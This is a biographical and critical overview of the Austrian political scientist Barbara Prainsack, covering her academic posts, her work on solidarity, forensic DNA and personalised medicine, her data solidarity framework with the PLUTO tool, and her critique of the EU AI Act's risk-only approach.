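# Barbara Prainsack: career, books and public roles, from genetics to data and AI governance

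## Education and university posts in Vienna and London

Barbara Prainsack is an Austrian political scientist and professor for comparative policy analysis at the University of Vienna. She studies health policy, the regulation of DNA technologies in medicine and police work, and solidarity, which she defines as a practice in which people accept costs to help others whom they see as similar to themselves in some relevant respect. Readers who follow AI governance are most likely to know her as chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that advises the European Commission. She has held that post since 2022. She has also argued that states should treat large language models as critical infrastructure and invest in publicly owned technology. She made this argument in a conversation with the journalist Matthias Pfeffer, published in March 2024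 by the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study. She began her career studying the politics of embryo research.

### Studies and first posts in Vienna

Prainsack studied political science at the University of Vienna and was finishing a master's degree there in 1998, when Herbert Gottweis arrived from Salzburg to take up a professorship. Gottweis had just published *Governing Molecules*, a study of how genetic engineering became controversial in Europe and the United States. Few political scientists worked on such subjects at the time. In *Obituary for Herbert Gottweis, Professor of Political Science, University of Vienna*, Prainsack (2014) recalled that his courses, which most students "had not considered possible" in a political science curriculum, ranged from statehood and collective identities to the governance of biotechnology. Gottweis expected students to engage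 with the assigned reading but let them bring in anything else they thought relevant, and they argued about what was relevant in almost every session.

Gottweis also founded the Life Science Governance Platform, a group within the department that researched the connections between science, society and government. Dozens of young researchers worked there, along with visitors from other disciplines and countries. Prainsack worked with Gottweis as a doctoral student, then as a postdoctoral researcher, research associate and lecturer, and said that time gave her confidence in her own research instincts. The obituary also records that she went against Gottweis's advice several times and sometimes regretted it.

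From January to June 2002, Prainsack was a visiting doctoral student in the Department of Behavioral Sciences at the University of California, San Francisco. Her adviser there was Adele Clarke, according to *Barbara Prainsack*, her membership entry at Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars. The entry is the most detailed record of her posts up to 2017. She completed her doctorate in 2004 with a thesis on how Israel regulates embryonic stem cell research and human cloning. The Austrian Political Science Association named it the best doctoral thesis in political science for 2003/2004.

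Official biographies differ slightly on her next posts. The CV on her University of Vienna staff page, *Univ. Prof. Dr. Barbara Prainsack*, lists a single postdoctoral period in the political science department from 2005 to 2007. Academia Europaea lists a postdoctoral post in 2004 and 2005 and a research associateship in 2006 and 2007, both at the Life Science Governance Platform. The second version is probably better because it is more precise and matches the order of jobs Prainsack gave in the obituary.

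In October 2005 Prainsack was a visiting professor at the Institute of International Studies of Ramkhamhaeng University in Bangkok. In the autumn of 2006 she was a guest researcher at a Cardiff University centre for the economic and social aspects of genomics, the study of whole genomes. A year later she moved to Britain, where she stayed for ten years. She later wrote that Gottweis had been very helpful with the move.

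### London, 2007 to 2017

Prainsack's first British post, from September 2007, was a senior lectureship at the Centre for Biomedicine & Society of King's College London. She held it for three years, then spent a year as Reader in Medicine, Science and Society at the same centre. A reader ranks just below a full professor in the British system, and the University of Vienna translates the grade as associate professor. Between April and July 2010 she was also a visiting lecturer in sociology at Goethe University in Frankfurt, under a German Academic Exchange Service scheme.

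Prainsack had trained as a political scientist, but none of her British posts was in a political science department. She worked instead among sociologists and others who study medicine and the life sciences. She kept her ties to Austria. In 2009 she joined the Austrian Bioethics Commission, which advises the federal government on ethical questions in medicine and biology. Her paper "The Power of Prediction", on how personal genomics became a problem for policymakers, won the Austrian Journal of Political Science's 2012 prize for the best article of 2011. From 2009 to 2014 she also represented the United Kingdom on the social sciences committee of COST, a European programme for research cooperation.

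Prainsack's first full professorship was at Brunel University in West London, from September 2011 to December 2012. Her title was Professor of Sociology and Politics of Bioscience in one record, while the other has "Life Sciences" in place of "Bioscience". While there, she also led a European Science Foundation study of personalised medicine with Aarno Palotie and Stephen Holgate. Personalised medicine uses genetic and other data about a person to tailor prevention and treatment to them, and it became the subject of one of her main books.

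In January 2013 Prainsack returned to King's, this time to the Department of Social Science, Health & Medicine. The records differ again here, but only on her rank. The University of Vienna lists her as a professor at King's from 2013 to 2017, while Academia Europaea lists a readership in sociology from January 2013 to August 2014 and a professorship of sociology from September 2014. The dated ranks are the better guide to her formal grade, since a short CV can easily combine two ranks in one line. However, Prainsack signed the Gottweis obituary, which the journal received on 15 April 2014, as Professor of Sociology at King's. She may have carried the title over from Brunel, though this is a guess.

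During her second period in London, Prainsack remained involved with genetics research and the police use of DNA. King's College London's *Professor Barbara Prainsack* lists an honorary senior research fellowship at the Department of Twin Research and Genetic Epidemiology at St Thomas' Hospital. It also links her to VISAGE, a project whose ethical and social strand dealt with forensic DNA phenotyping, which predicts a person's visible traits from a DNA sample. From 2015 to 2017 she sat on the ethics group of the United Kingdom's National DNA Database, and in 2016 the Rockefeller Foundation made her a Bellagio Fellow.

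### The Vienna chair and the study of solidarity

In October 2017 Prainsack became a professor in the department where she had studied, and where Gottweis had taught until his death in March 2014. An Academia Europaea biography from July 2019 still listed her as a professor in both Vienna and London. King's now lists her as a visiting professor of sociology.

In Vienna she directs the Centre for the Study of Contemporary Solidarity (CeSCoS), which is part of the political science department. The University of Vienna's description of the centre gives no founding date, but it lists the health governance researcher Katharina T. Paul as an active member from 2017 to 2021. The centre has therefore existed since at least 2017, the year Prainsack took up the chair.

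CeSCoS studies how people support one another and how such support becomes part of rules and institutions, most often using examples from health care. In its mission statement, the centre rejects the idea of solidarity as a "feel-good" notion or a relic, and proposes to use it as a principle for structuring practices and institutions. Its members declare that only more solidarity can meet today's challenges, but its younger researchers also study bad examples of it. Natalia Varabyeu Kancelova is writing a dissertation on "unsolidarity", comparing how refugees in Vienna and Bratislava experience support and its absence in daily life. Elias Weiss works on misappropriated solidarity and wrote a master's thesis on the GameStop episode of early 2021, when small investors coordinated on internet forums to drive up the struggling retailer's share price. In the Berlin conversation, Prainsack told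 Pfeffer that solidarity "is not always good", because every arrangement for mutual support also excludes some people.

Four other researchers make up the rest of the team around the director:

- Magdalena Eitenberger, a postdoctoral researcher, works on digital health and wrote her doctoral thesis on technology for type 1 diabetes and the policy decisions about it in Austria.
- Isabella M. Radhuber studies the politics of climate, environment and health.
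- Jensen Karl Sass works on democratic theory, at present on the social and cultural foundations of trust and solidarity.
- Hendrik Wagenaar, a policy scholar who also advises the International School for Government at King's, wrote *The Pandemic Within* (2021) with Prainsack. In 2003 Wagenaar and Gottweis had together set up a European standing group on interpretive policy analysis, which studies the meanings that people attach to policies.

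The centre also has a wider circle of affiliates beyond this core, most of them with the title of Solidarity Fellow. They include the King's sociologist Nikolas Rose, the bioethicist Silvia Camporesi and the geographer Gertrude Saxinger, who examines social justice in mining regions. Some of the fellows' projects concern data and automation. Puneet Kishor looks for a balance between sharing medical data and keeping it private, Lukas Schlögl has explored how automation at work relates to political behaviour, and Saheli Datta worked on the ethics of European robotics research with both civilian and military uses. Several of the profiles are years old, so the list shows the centre's reach over time better than its present size.

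The largest joint project has been "Solidarity in Times of a Pandemic" (SolPan), an interview study that began in 2020. Prainsack leads it with Saxinger as co-lead, and SolPan's *Team* lists country teams in ten European states, including Austria, Germany, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom. Radhuber started and leads a sister consortium in Latin America with more than 100 researchers from 12 countries. The centre has only a handful of staff in Vienna and depends on partners who run their own national teams. Two of these partners had already written books with Prainsack: Helena Machado, one of the leaders in Portugal, and the bioethicist Alena Buyx, who led the 2020 interviews in German-speaking Switzerland.

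The centre also brings outside scholars to Vienna. In May 2025 it held a keynote lecture by Sally Scholz, according to the University of Vienna's *Past Events*. Scholz proposed a model of civic solidarity that does not depend on fixed criteria of citizenship. The lecture was on the first day of a three-day symposium at the university on solidarity in health care, which covered subjects including biobanks, organ donation and human milk banks.

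### The digital practices platform and the Vienna Center for Advanced Studies

The university set up Prainsack's second Vienna group, the Research Platform "Governance of Digital Practices", in January 2020, with Prainsack as head and the legal scholar Nikolaus Forgó as deputy. The University of Vienna's *Governance of Digital Practices* lists the faculties of social sciences, law, and business, economics and statistics as participants. The platform launched publicly on 14 January 2021 with an online event, which El-Sayed and Mayer described for the platform's website in *Think Big and Think Brave*.

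The platform's members asked how ideas about data governance shift power and resources, whether existing law suits digital health platforms, and where open data falls short as a remedy for global imbalances in research capacity. They also asked how to increase the public value of data use, meaning its benefits to people and society weighed against its risks. Prainsack and the science and technology scholar Ulrike Felt supervised one of the doctoral projects, on knowledge-intensive human work in the age of digital transformation. The platform ran until 2024 and has formally ended, according to the University of Vienna's *Welcome to our research platform*, although some biographies still list Prainsack as its director.

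Prainsack was a fellow of the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin in 2023/24, where she worked on a book about solidarity and the welfare state. In March 2025 the University of Vienna opened a similar institute, the Vienna Center for Advanced Studies (ViCAS). Four professors lead it for a three-year term, one each from the humanities, the life sciences, the natural sciences and the social sciences. According to ViCAS, Prainsack is the social scientist and the microbiologist Michael Wagner is the spokesperson. A short biography from Euro-CASE, a federation of European engineering academies, lists her simply as director, which overstates her role because the post is shared.

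ViCAS planned to award 21 fellowships a year: ten for researchers within eight years of their doctorate, ten for established academics and one for a fellow chosen by the rector. Each lasts nine months and requires the fellow to be in Vienna. According to LISAvienna, which promotes the life sciences in the city, the first group was due to arrive in October 2026. Their fields include neurobiology, high-performance computing, philology, governance and ethics.

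### Academies and prizes

The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elected Prainsack a foreign member in 2017, and acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, elected her in 2021. The University of Vienna dates her election to Academia Europaea to 2017, but the academy's own entry lists 2019, which is the safer date. The Austrian Academy of Sciences made her a corresponding member in 2022. The Kreisky Forum (2026), a Viennese institution for political debate of which she is vice-president, reported that the academy admitted her again on 26 March 2026 in a group of 46 new members. A later biography from the forum lists her as a full member.

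In August 2026 the City of Vienna named Prainsack the winner of its 10,000-euro prize for the humanities, social sciences, cultural studies, law and economics (News.at, *Preise der Stadt Wien gehen heuer an Barbara Prainsack und Günter Blöschl*, 2026). The city presented the year's awards at the City Hall on 4 November.

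## Books on genetics, solidarity and personalised medicine

### Embryo research in Israel

Prainsack's doctoral thesis, "Negotiating Life", dealt with Israel, which regulated embryo research and cloning very lightly. In 1999 the Israeli parliament imposed a five-year ban on reproductive cloning, which would produce a child genetically identical to another person, and in 2004 it renewed the ban. At that time Israel had no official rules on cloning embryos for research, or on embryonic stem cells, which come from very early embryos and can grow into any type of tissue. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reported that a few researchers on committees made the decisions. The health ministry published no reports on the controversial techniques it had approved, and there was no public debate.

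Prainsack wanted to explain why technologies that work with embryos caused so little conflict in Israel when they divided parliaments elsewhere. She argued that religion and demography both made these technologies easier to accept. Jewish religious law does not give an embryo outside the womb the status of a person, and Israeli politicians have long treated a high Jewish birth rate as important to the country's survival.

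According to hPSCreg, a European registry of stem cell lines, the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities considered the views of three major religions alongside the science in its policy advice, and took 14 days as the limit for using an embryo in research. Oversight has since become strict, but researchers may still take stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment, and Israel permits therapeutic cloning.

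In 2008 Prainsack and Robert Gmeiner published a study of the politics of stem cell research in Austria. In 2011 she wrote again about Israel, in an article on the lessons of its stem cell regulation.

### Prisoners and DNA evidence

Her next large subject was police use of genetics. She and Richard Hindmarsh, an Australian scholar of science and technology policy, edited *Genetic Suspects* (2010), a volume on how countries govern forensic DNA databases, the collections of DNA profiles that police or states use to link people to crimes. The contributors cover legal, ethical and social issues, including public involvement and transparency.

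Prainsack's second book on forensic DNA, *Tracing Technologies* (2012), written with the Portuguese sociologist Helena Machado, draws on over 50 interviews with prisoners in Portugal and Austria. Researchers had already studied the "CSI effect", the idea that television crime dramas lead jurors, judges and police investigators to put too much weight on high-tech evidence, above all DNA. They had paid much less attention to the people whom the police use DNA to identify. Wyatt (2012), in *Book Review*, called it the first book of its kind to consider prisoners as stakeholders. Wise (2016) noted in *Review of Helena Machado and Barbara Prainsack, 'Tracing technologies'* that nobody knew what part new technologies played in an offender's decision to accept a plea bargain, or how much offenders learned about crime scenes from the media.

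Prainsack and her colleague Kitzberger asked prisoners in Austria how they understood DNA technologies and how they tried to avoid leaving traces at crime scenes. The Austrian government had authorised and paid for the interviews. Machado's team then planned a Portuguese study, with Prainsack as a consultant, to find out whether prisoners accepted the DNA database, whether they thought it worked, and how they expected it to affect their return to society. A related chapter, *The Molecular Leviathan?*, connects the Austrian men's views of DNA evidence with their life stories and their accounts of what led to their imprisonment.

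The clearest finding comes from the Portuguese side. In *Prisoners' views of CSI's portrayal of forensic identification technologies*, Machado (2012) found that prisoners were relatively sceptical of television stories in which DNA is infallible and the best tool for solving crimes. They judged the technology by what they knew of real crimes and investigations, which counts against the idea that crime dramas mislead everyone in the same way. But the sample is small and includes only prisoners, so it cannot show what offenders in general believe. Prainsack later took this knowledge to the ethics group of the United Kingdom's National DNA Database.

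### A definition of solidarity

In 2011 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that reports on ethical issues in biology and medicine, made Prainsack its Solidarity Fellow for six months. She and Alena Buyx, then the council's assistant director, reviewed how writers on bioethics used the word "solidarity". They found that people on opposing sides of the same disputes appealed to it. In the 1990s, for example, both supporters and opponents of letting insurers use genetic information did so.

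In *Solidarity* (2011), Prainsack and Buyx proposed a working definition of solidarity based on shared practices of accepting costs to help others. They developed it in a German book in 2016 and then in *Solidarity in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2017). The 2017 book describes solidarity as "an enacted commitment to carry 'costs'", which may be financial, emotional or of another kind. Its definition also requires helpers to recognise a relevant similarity between themselves and the people they help.

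In the definition, "enacted" means that a feeling is not enough. A passenger on a delayed plane who feels sorry for a neighbour about to miss a connecting flight has empathy, but practises solidarity only by helping, for example by lending the neighbour a phone to make new arrangements. The "cost" may be as small as lending a phone or as large as giving up an organ. The relevant similarity depends on the situation. On the plane, it is that both travellers will miss their connections, and whether one of them has diabetes is irrelevant. The helper may also benefit, as long as the help does not depend on a reward.

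Solidarity under this definition is not necessarily good. Prainsack and Buyx give the example of someone who identifies with a violent separatist group and joins its army. This counts as solidarity because the person accepts a burden to help people they see as similar to themselves, even though most people would condemn the act.

Solidarity can exist at three levels, which they call tiers:

- Between individuals, one person helps another, as on the plane.
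- Within groups, the help becomes normal conduct. People with the same disease may share health information and raise money for research.
- In institutions and law, contracts, statutes or treaties make the help binding. The welfare state is the main example.

In 2011 Prainsack and Buyx held that the legal level never exists without earlier practices at the lower levels. By 2017 they had softened this to "typically – but not always". The lower levels can also disappear first. In *Solidarity in Contemporary Bioethics* (2012), Prainsack and Buyx used this to explain crises of solidarity, in which formal arrangements outlast the everyday practices beneath them. Some writers think European welfare states are in this position.

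### How it differs from charity and altruism

Charity also involves giving something up for others, but the better-off give to the worse-off, who have no legal or political claim to the help. In solidarity the two sides are equals in the respect that matters, such as having the same illness, even if one is much richer. Solidarity can also become a right, as when a health system guarantees treatment, whereas no law can compel charity.

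Prainsack and Buyx object to the term "altruism" because it divides actions into selfish and selfless ones. In their view, people's interests form through their relationships, so concern for oneself and concern for others are usually mixed. Altruism can also be a general attitude towards everyone, while solidarity consists of concrete practices among people who have something in common. Altruism does not require inequality, since someone with very little can act altruistically towards someone with a lot.

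This has practical consequences for organ donation. British regulators describe a living person's gift of an organ to a stranger as "altruistic". Dove (2017), in *Book review*, reports that Prainsack and Buyx think this label may put off potential donors whose motive is closer to solidarity, and that they want policymakers to present such gifts as acts of solidarity too. Their prediction about donors seems plausible, but a survey or trial would have to test it.

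### An example: consent in biobanks

Prainsack and Buyx used biobanks, which are collections of biological samples and health data for research, to show what their theory would change. Participants usually consent to a specific use of their samples, so researchers who later want to study something else may have to contact everyone again. Specific consent works badly for large biobanks, because researchers often search the data for patterns without a fixed question. It also costs money that could go into research. Prainsack and Buyx judged the risks to participants to be very small in most cases.

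Their alternative starts with a participation agreement:

1. The biobank explains its mission, funding, governance and commercial arrangements. It lists the risks and benefits it can foresee, and admits that the list may be incomplete and that future research may differ from anything now planned.
2. The participant considers these points, including the worst case for themselves and their family, and decides whether to sign.
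3. After that, the biobank does not have to ask again for each new study. It contacts people individually only about results likely to matter for their health, and makes other findings available online where it can.
4. If someone suffers harm, such as discrimination by an employer or insurer, a committee decides on compensation, and the biobank pays from a fund set aside for this purpose.

In Prainsack and Buyx's model of solidarity in biobanks, participants show solidarity as individuals by accepting some uncertainty to help other patients. At the group level, the biobank treats participants as partners and must be honest with them. At the legal level, it has a duty to share data with other researchers. In return for participation, it must also put urgent health needs before profit. Prainsack and Buyx expected most biobanks of this kind to be publicly funded.

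Critics of broad consent argue that nobody can give informed consent to research that does not exist yet. Prainsack and Buyx reply that an autonomous person can knowingly accept some uncertainty, as people do in most areas of life. They cite an American study of almost 800 people, many of whom wanted a real choice when they joined a biobank but were willing to leave later uses open. They also cite the TwinsUK study in London, which asked 6,000 volunteers to consent again to a new use of their DNA data. Only one per cent did not agree. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because these people had already volunteered for research. It also shows that asking again is possible, but not what it costs.

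The 2017 book applies most of this model to health databases more widely. It is an early version of Prainsack's work on data solidarity, which also relies on sharing benefits and compensating people for harm.

### Objections to the theory

The oldest complaint about solidarity is that it is too vague to guide anyone. The definition partly addresses this by separating solidarity from empathy, charity and reciprocity, but it leaves open which similarity should count when people disagree. Some people want smokers to pay more for health insurance because their habits impose costs on everyone else, while others oppose this because it singles out members of the same community. Both groups can appeal to solidarity. Prainsack and Buyx accept that interpretations will sometimes differ and call for further debate when they do.

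Dove called the 2017 book "brilliant" but found a problem in how its levels relate. Prainsack and Buyx write in a footnote that voluntary practices among individuals are a "vital precondition" for laws based on solidarity. Dove asks whether they would call a law without such roots illegitimate because it does not reflect the society's norms. They appear not to have answered the review directly. Their statement that legal solidarity "typically" follows informal practice leaves room for exceptions, but it is hard to reconcile with the footnote. The simplest fix would be to treat this order as a common historical pattern and judge a law's legitimacy on other grounds.

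In the book, Prainsack and Buyx partly answer the related worry that solidarity cannot simply be demanded of people. They argue that societies that want more solidarity must support social practices that make people aware of what they have in common.

### Data, work and the "empowered" patient

Doctors have always adapted treatment to each patient. In *Personalized Medicine* (2017), Prainsack argues that the modern version, which many people associate mainly with genetics, is new in the amount and type of data it uses. Medicine now gives most value to information that computers can process, and collects it throughout people's lives. This information includes data from smart watches, mood trackers and online symptom diaries, as well as genomes and scans.

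Much of this data exists only because patients wear devices, fill in forms and report side effects. Health organisations and companies often call this participation and say that it empowers patients. Prainsack points out that the enthusiasm for participation has come at a time when medicine is "particularly hungry for data". Her cases include PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record and compare their experiences of illness, and companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers. Some apparently patient-led research belongs to firms that profit from contributors' unpaid work.

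Prainsack argues that personalised medicine empowers some patients, but that control over the data often moves to companies and that people who refuse to take part can face disadvantages. Others cannot take part because they lack money or technical skills. Their absence also damages the research, since the data under-represent older people, people with less education and people in poorer countries.

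Prainsack would keep personalised medicine, but argues that it "requires more solidarity, not less". She wants it to include "social biomarkers", her term for the habits, emotions and shared experiences that matter to patients in their care. She also calls for transparent algorithms and universal, affordable health care.

In *Justice and Solidarity in Post-genomic, Post-personalized Times*, Wahlberg (2020), an anthropologist in Copenhagen, favourably reviewed the book together with Jenny Reardon's *The Postgenomic Condition*. He praised the meticulous research behind both and agreed that scientists, insurers and companies have benefited most so far. His reservation was that universal health care was unlikely in the United States, so he asked whether other forms of solidarity were imaginable there, or whether solidarity was at work in American medicine at all. This is a serious objection to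 the book's proposals, because many of its examples are American companies and its main remedy depends on institutions that Europe already has. It matters less for the book's diagnosis, which holds wherever patients supply data that others control.

The medical anthropologist Nadine Levin was more critical. In *Review of Personalized Medicine*, Levin (2018) credited Prainsack with a clear account of who gains and loses power, but found too little direct evidence from the people concerned. For example, Prainsack argues that computer analysis of medical images takes expertise away from radiologists and gives companies a role in diagnosis. Levin notes that the radiologists' accounts are missing. Some might welcome a tool that gives them time for other work.

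Levin also doubts the proposed remedy. A data system can use emotions and experiences only after someone turns them into measurements, and some experiences are easier to measure than others. Hospitals already collect data on patient experience and often tie it to business results, so more personal data could strengthen the incentives that Prainsack criticises. This objection is stronger than Levin's first, which interviews with radiologists could address, because it challenges the solution itself.

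### Solidarity during COVID-19

The pandemic gave Prainsack a chance to study how people practised solidarity. In February 2020 researchers in Vienna began planning SolPan, the interview study that she leads. Their funding bid failed, so everyone worked on it voluntarily. According to SolPan's *Solidarity in times of a pandemic*, the members jointly own the data and instruments, decide on matters such as authorship in regular meetings, and encourage early-career researchers to lead parts of the work.

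The main European results appear in *Solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), by Kieslich, Fiske and colleagues, including Prainsack. They analysed 643 interviews from Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, German-speaking Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The analysis excludes Portugal, the tenth country in the wider project. The teams interviewed people in April and May 2020, during the first lockdowns, and the same participants again in October. Interviews lasted 25 to 90 minutes.

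The interviewers asked people how they protected themselves, whom they helped and what they thought of government measures. They avoided the word "solidarity" so as not to prompt the answers that seemed expected. The researchers then used the 2017 definition to analyse the answers, looking for the costs people accepted, the groups they identified with and the level at which the help took place.

In spring they found a lot of help between individuals and within small groups. People shopped for elderly neighbours, set up telephone rotas for those living alone and followed the rules to protect others. Some broke the rules for the same reason. One group in a Belgian student residence, for example, invited a lonely friend to dinner every day. Obeying the rules was therefore not the same as acting in solidarity. Many participants were also unimpressed by the public applause for health workers,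 which required almost nothing of those clapping and in most countries brought no extra money for hospitals.

By October many were tired, and some had stopped helping because it had become too difficult. They wanted governments to do more, especially for people who had lost work. Kieslich and colleagues concluded that help between individuals cannot last without steady support from institutions. In the original theory, laws and institutions usually grow out of informal help, and the interviews suggest that informal help also depends on institutions.

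The evidence for this conclusion has limits, because the sample was neither random nor representative and the researchers did not compare the countries systematically. Some participants also gave a simpler reason for the decline, saying that older people were going out again and needed less help. The interviews are good evidence of how people understood the change, but they cannot establish how much of it came from weak government support. *Solidarity and reciprocity during the COVID-19 pandemic* records that the German team continued after the October round and interviewed 40 people in October 2021.

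Kieslich and colleagues nevertheless recommended better rewards or working conditions for health workers, vaccine sharing with countries that had less access, and a universal basic income, which some participants in Austria and Germany had also proposed.

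## From health data to work and AI

Prainsack and Buyx designed their biobank model for people who had signed up for research. Companies and authorities get much of their data about people in other ways, and its use can affect people who never supplied any. In the early 2020s Prainsack widened her focus from biobanks to digital data in general. She called her approach to governing this data "data solidarity". It aims to share the benefits and risks of data use across society. By 2024 she was applying the same reasoning to AI.

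### Data solidarity

Data protection rules rely heavily on individual control, mostly through consent. In *Data solidarity*, a short comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Prainsack, El-Sayed, Forgó and colleagues (2022) agreed that this control matters but argued that it is not enough. One person has little power against a large company. Data use can also harm people whose own data was not used. For example, an insurer might learn from volunteers' records that people in one district fall ill more often, and raise premiums for everyone there, including residents who refused consent.

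People who suffer harm often have no remedy, because they cannot prove who caused it or because nobody broke the law. Consent does not give them a share of the profits either.

Prainsack and her co-authors proposed three aims, which they call pillars:

- **Make valuable uses easier.** Where data use is likely to benefit the public without grave risks, public bodies should cut red tape or offer money and practical help.
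- **Prevent and repair harm.** The law should ban uses that carry serious risks and offer little benefit, with fines that multiply for repeat offenders. People who suffer harm anyway need help that is easy to get.
- **Return some of the profit.** Part of what companies earn from data should go back to the people and communities who made it possible, for example through taxes on digital business.

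Prainsack (2021) complained that companies often find it much easier to use even sensitive personal data than universities and public hospitals do. She therefore wants to loosen the rules for some users and tighten them for others, rather than simply make privacy rules stricter.

People who suffer harm would get help from new "harm mitigation bodies", which Prainsack had proposed in 2020 with Aisling McMahon and Alena Buyx. The idea resembles the compensation fund in the biobank model, but on the scale of a region, a country or a group of countries. Courts normally require proof of who caused a harm, whereas these bodies would support anyone whom data use had "plausibly" harmed and who had no other recourse. They would supplement existing legal remedies.

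It is less clear who would run the harm mitigation bodies. *Data solidarity* (El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack, 2025), a longer paper on putting the idea into practice, proposes that policymakers set up the bodies and that the organisations using the data be responsible for the daily work of harm mitigation. This could create a conflict of interest, since an organisation might end up handling complaints about itself.

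### Four types of data use

Prainsack and her co-authors sort data uses by their risk and their public value.

| Type | Risk | Public value | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | High | Support the use |
| B | Low | Low | Allow it, but share commercial profits with the public |
| C | High | High | Stop it unless the risks fall to an acceptable level |
| D | High | Low | Ban it |

Help for people who suffer harm must be available for all four types. This includes type D, because some companies will break the ban.

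The scheme is ambiguous about whether companies that do something useful should share their profits. A firm that develops a good diagnostic test from hospital data would belong to type A, for which the scheme does not mention profit-sharing. Yet Prainsack and colleagues also wrote that some profit should return to the public wherever companies earn money from data. El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack later emphasized profit-sharing for uses without significant public value. In her Berlin conversation with Matthias Pfeffer, Prainsack took the broader view that commercial profit from data is legitimate, but that companies should share more of it with the people the data comes from.

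### Measuring public value with PLUTO

Prainsack and her colleagues in Vienna built an online questionnaire called PLUTO (Public Value Assessment Tool) to decide which type a data use belongs to. Its 25 questions fall into four groups:

1. **The user.** Who wants the data, for what purpose, who finances them, and how open have they been in the past?
2. **The benefits.** Who gains? Benefits count for more when they reach poorer countries or groups that anti-discrimination law protects. Benefits to the environment count too.
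3. **The risks.** Do they fall on people who are already vulnerable? Could the use damage the environment or harm future generations, and does the user speak openly about the risks?
4. **The safeguards.** Has the user assessed the risks, is the result binding, and does anyone watch for new harms?

The answers raise or lower the scores for benefit and risk, and the two scores place the use in one of the four types.

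The team drafted the questions in early 2023, then showed them to 25 experts and to graduate students at a summer school and a winter school. One change that followed was to replace "dual use", the possibility that someone could turn a technology to harmful ends, with a question about steps to limit unintended harm. Many people did not know the term, and its legal meaning differs between countries.

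The team also tried PLUTO on real cases and adjusted the weight of each question until the scores matched their own judgement of the benefits and risks. This makes the tool consistent with its developers' views but does not show that those views are right. Organisations can change the weights to suit their own priorities, so two versions of PLUTO could give different results for the same case.

### An example: two requests for hospital data

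Suppose a hospital holds the records of 50,000 people with diabetes and receives two requests to use them. A team at a public university wants to find out which patients are most likely to lose their sight. An advertising firm wants to market diet products to people with the disease.

Both want the same sensitive health data, so a rule based only on the type of data would treat them alike, but PLUTO distinguishes between them. The university team has a public purpose, and patients would gain from earlier treatment. The main risk is that someone could identify individual patients. If the team works in a secure system and accepts binding checks, the project is probably type A, and the hospital should help it. If security is weak, the project becomes type C and has to wait until the team reduces the risk.

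The second request would mostly benefit the firm and its clients, while people who are ill would bear the risks. That suggests it is type D, so the hospital should refuse it. If the firm asked only for the number of diabetes patients in each region, the risk would be much lower, and the request might be type B. The hospital could then allow it if the firm shared some of its profit.

El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack say that data solidarity differs from current law mainly by focusing on how data is used, whereas current law sorts data mostly by type. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already limits the purposes for which organisations may use personal data and has special provisions for research. Data solidarity would also add active support for valuable uses and a claim on profits.

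### Can a questionnaire measure public value?

Some people who tested PLUTO doubted that a "tick-box" approach was enough. They also asked whether anyone could trust what companies reported about their own data practices.

El-Sayed and colleagues reply that PLUTO should support structured debate and that nobody should treat its result as infallible. They publish the weights so others can contest them. Many of PLUTO's questions also concern an organisation's past conduct, which is harder to embellish than its plans.

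This is a good answer as long as PLUTO remains an aid to discussion. However, they also suggest that public bodies could prioritise data requests with high public value, that regulators could refuse licences to users whose projects have negative value, and that certificates could mark the value of standard data uses. Applicants would then have a strong reason to give flattering answers, and the proposal does not yet include the independent check this would require.

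El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that PLUTO could miss a benefit of personalised advertisements, which might persuade people to buy more sustainable products. They accept that any score simplifies complicated cases and that people will disagree about what public value means. They still prefer a structured score to unaided judgement because it is more consistent.

Their real-world example is Sidewalk Labs, Google's plan for a sensor-filled "smart" district in Toronto. The project promised less traffic and more affordable housing but left it unclear who would own the data. PLUTO could have drawn attention to risky practices such as continuous location tracking. El-Sayed and colleagues only sketch this analysis and leave full case studies to later work.

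Data solidarity has spread beyond the university. A brochure from Belgium's health data agency, HDA, explains the three pillars to the public. It also says that people's data can help to heal others, which puts more weight on contributing data than Prainsack usually does. In 2025 she and three colleagues published a guide for governments, businesses and civil society groups. According to the University of Vienna's *New publication*, it covers PLUTO, harm mitigation bodies and benefit-sharing agreements. The brochure and the guide show interest in data solidarity, but they are not evidence that it has changed how anyone regulates data.

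### The AI Act

In 2024 Prainsack and the legal scholar Nikolaus Forgó applied the argument about public value to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and imposes stricter duties on the riskier ones. In *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, published in *Nature Medicine*, they objected that the Act focuses on risk without considering benefits. They warned that this could hold back new technology and still fail to protect the public.

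The four types of data use help explain how both could happen at once. A law based only on risk treats types C and D alike. A system that finds cancers early may face the same burden as an equally risky one that helps hardly anyone, so the law may discourage the first and tolerate the second. It also treats types A and B alike, so a harmless but useless product faces the same rules as a harmless and valuable one. Prainsack and Forgó would add an assessment of public benefit.

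Companies could exaggerate benefits to excuse risks. Data solidarity partly guards against this, because a type C use may not go ahead until its risks are acceptable, however valuable it is. The criticism of the Act is slightly too broad, because its drafters did not ignore benefits entirely. The Act allows developers of some public-interest systems to reuse personal data in supervised test environments.

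Other writers on EU technology law share parts of the complaint. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* argues that the public bears the main costs and risks of AI innovation without any guaranteed benefit. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* defends risk-based regulation but finds that important parts of the Act do not follow that approach. It proposes fixing this with the tools already in the Act, a smaller change than a new test of public benefit.

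The Act began requiring transparency about the use of AI on 2 August 2026, after the article appeared, according to the University of Graz's *Gewinn und Gefahr*. A representative survey by the university's researchers found that the law's risk ratings sometimes differ considerably from what people in Austria consider dangerous. People may therefore disagree about risk as well as public value.

The rules for medical AI were still under discussion in the spring. *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* (2026), a report by HealthAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI in health, described proposals to simplify EU law that could make the Act's requirements part of the existing approval process for medical devices. That process already requires manufacturers to weigh a device's benefits against its risks. The change could therefore bring medical AI closer to what Prainsack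 and Forgó want, although clinical benefit to patients is narrower than public value.

### Statements on AI

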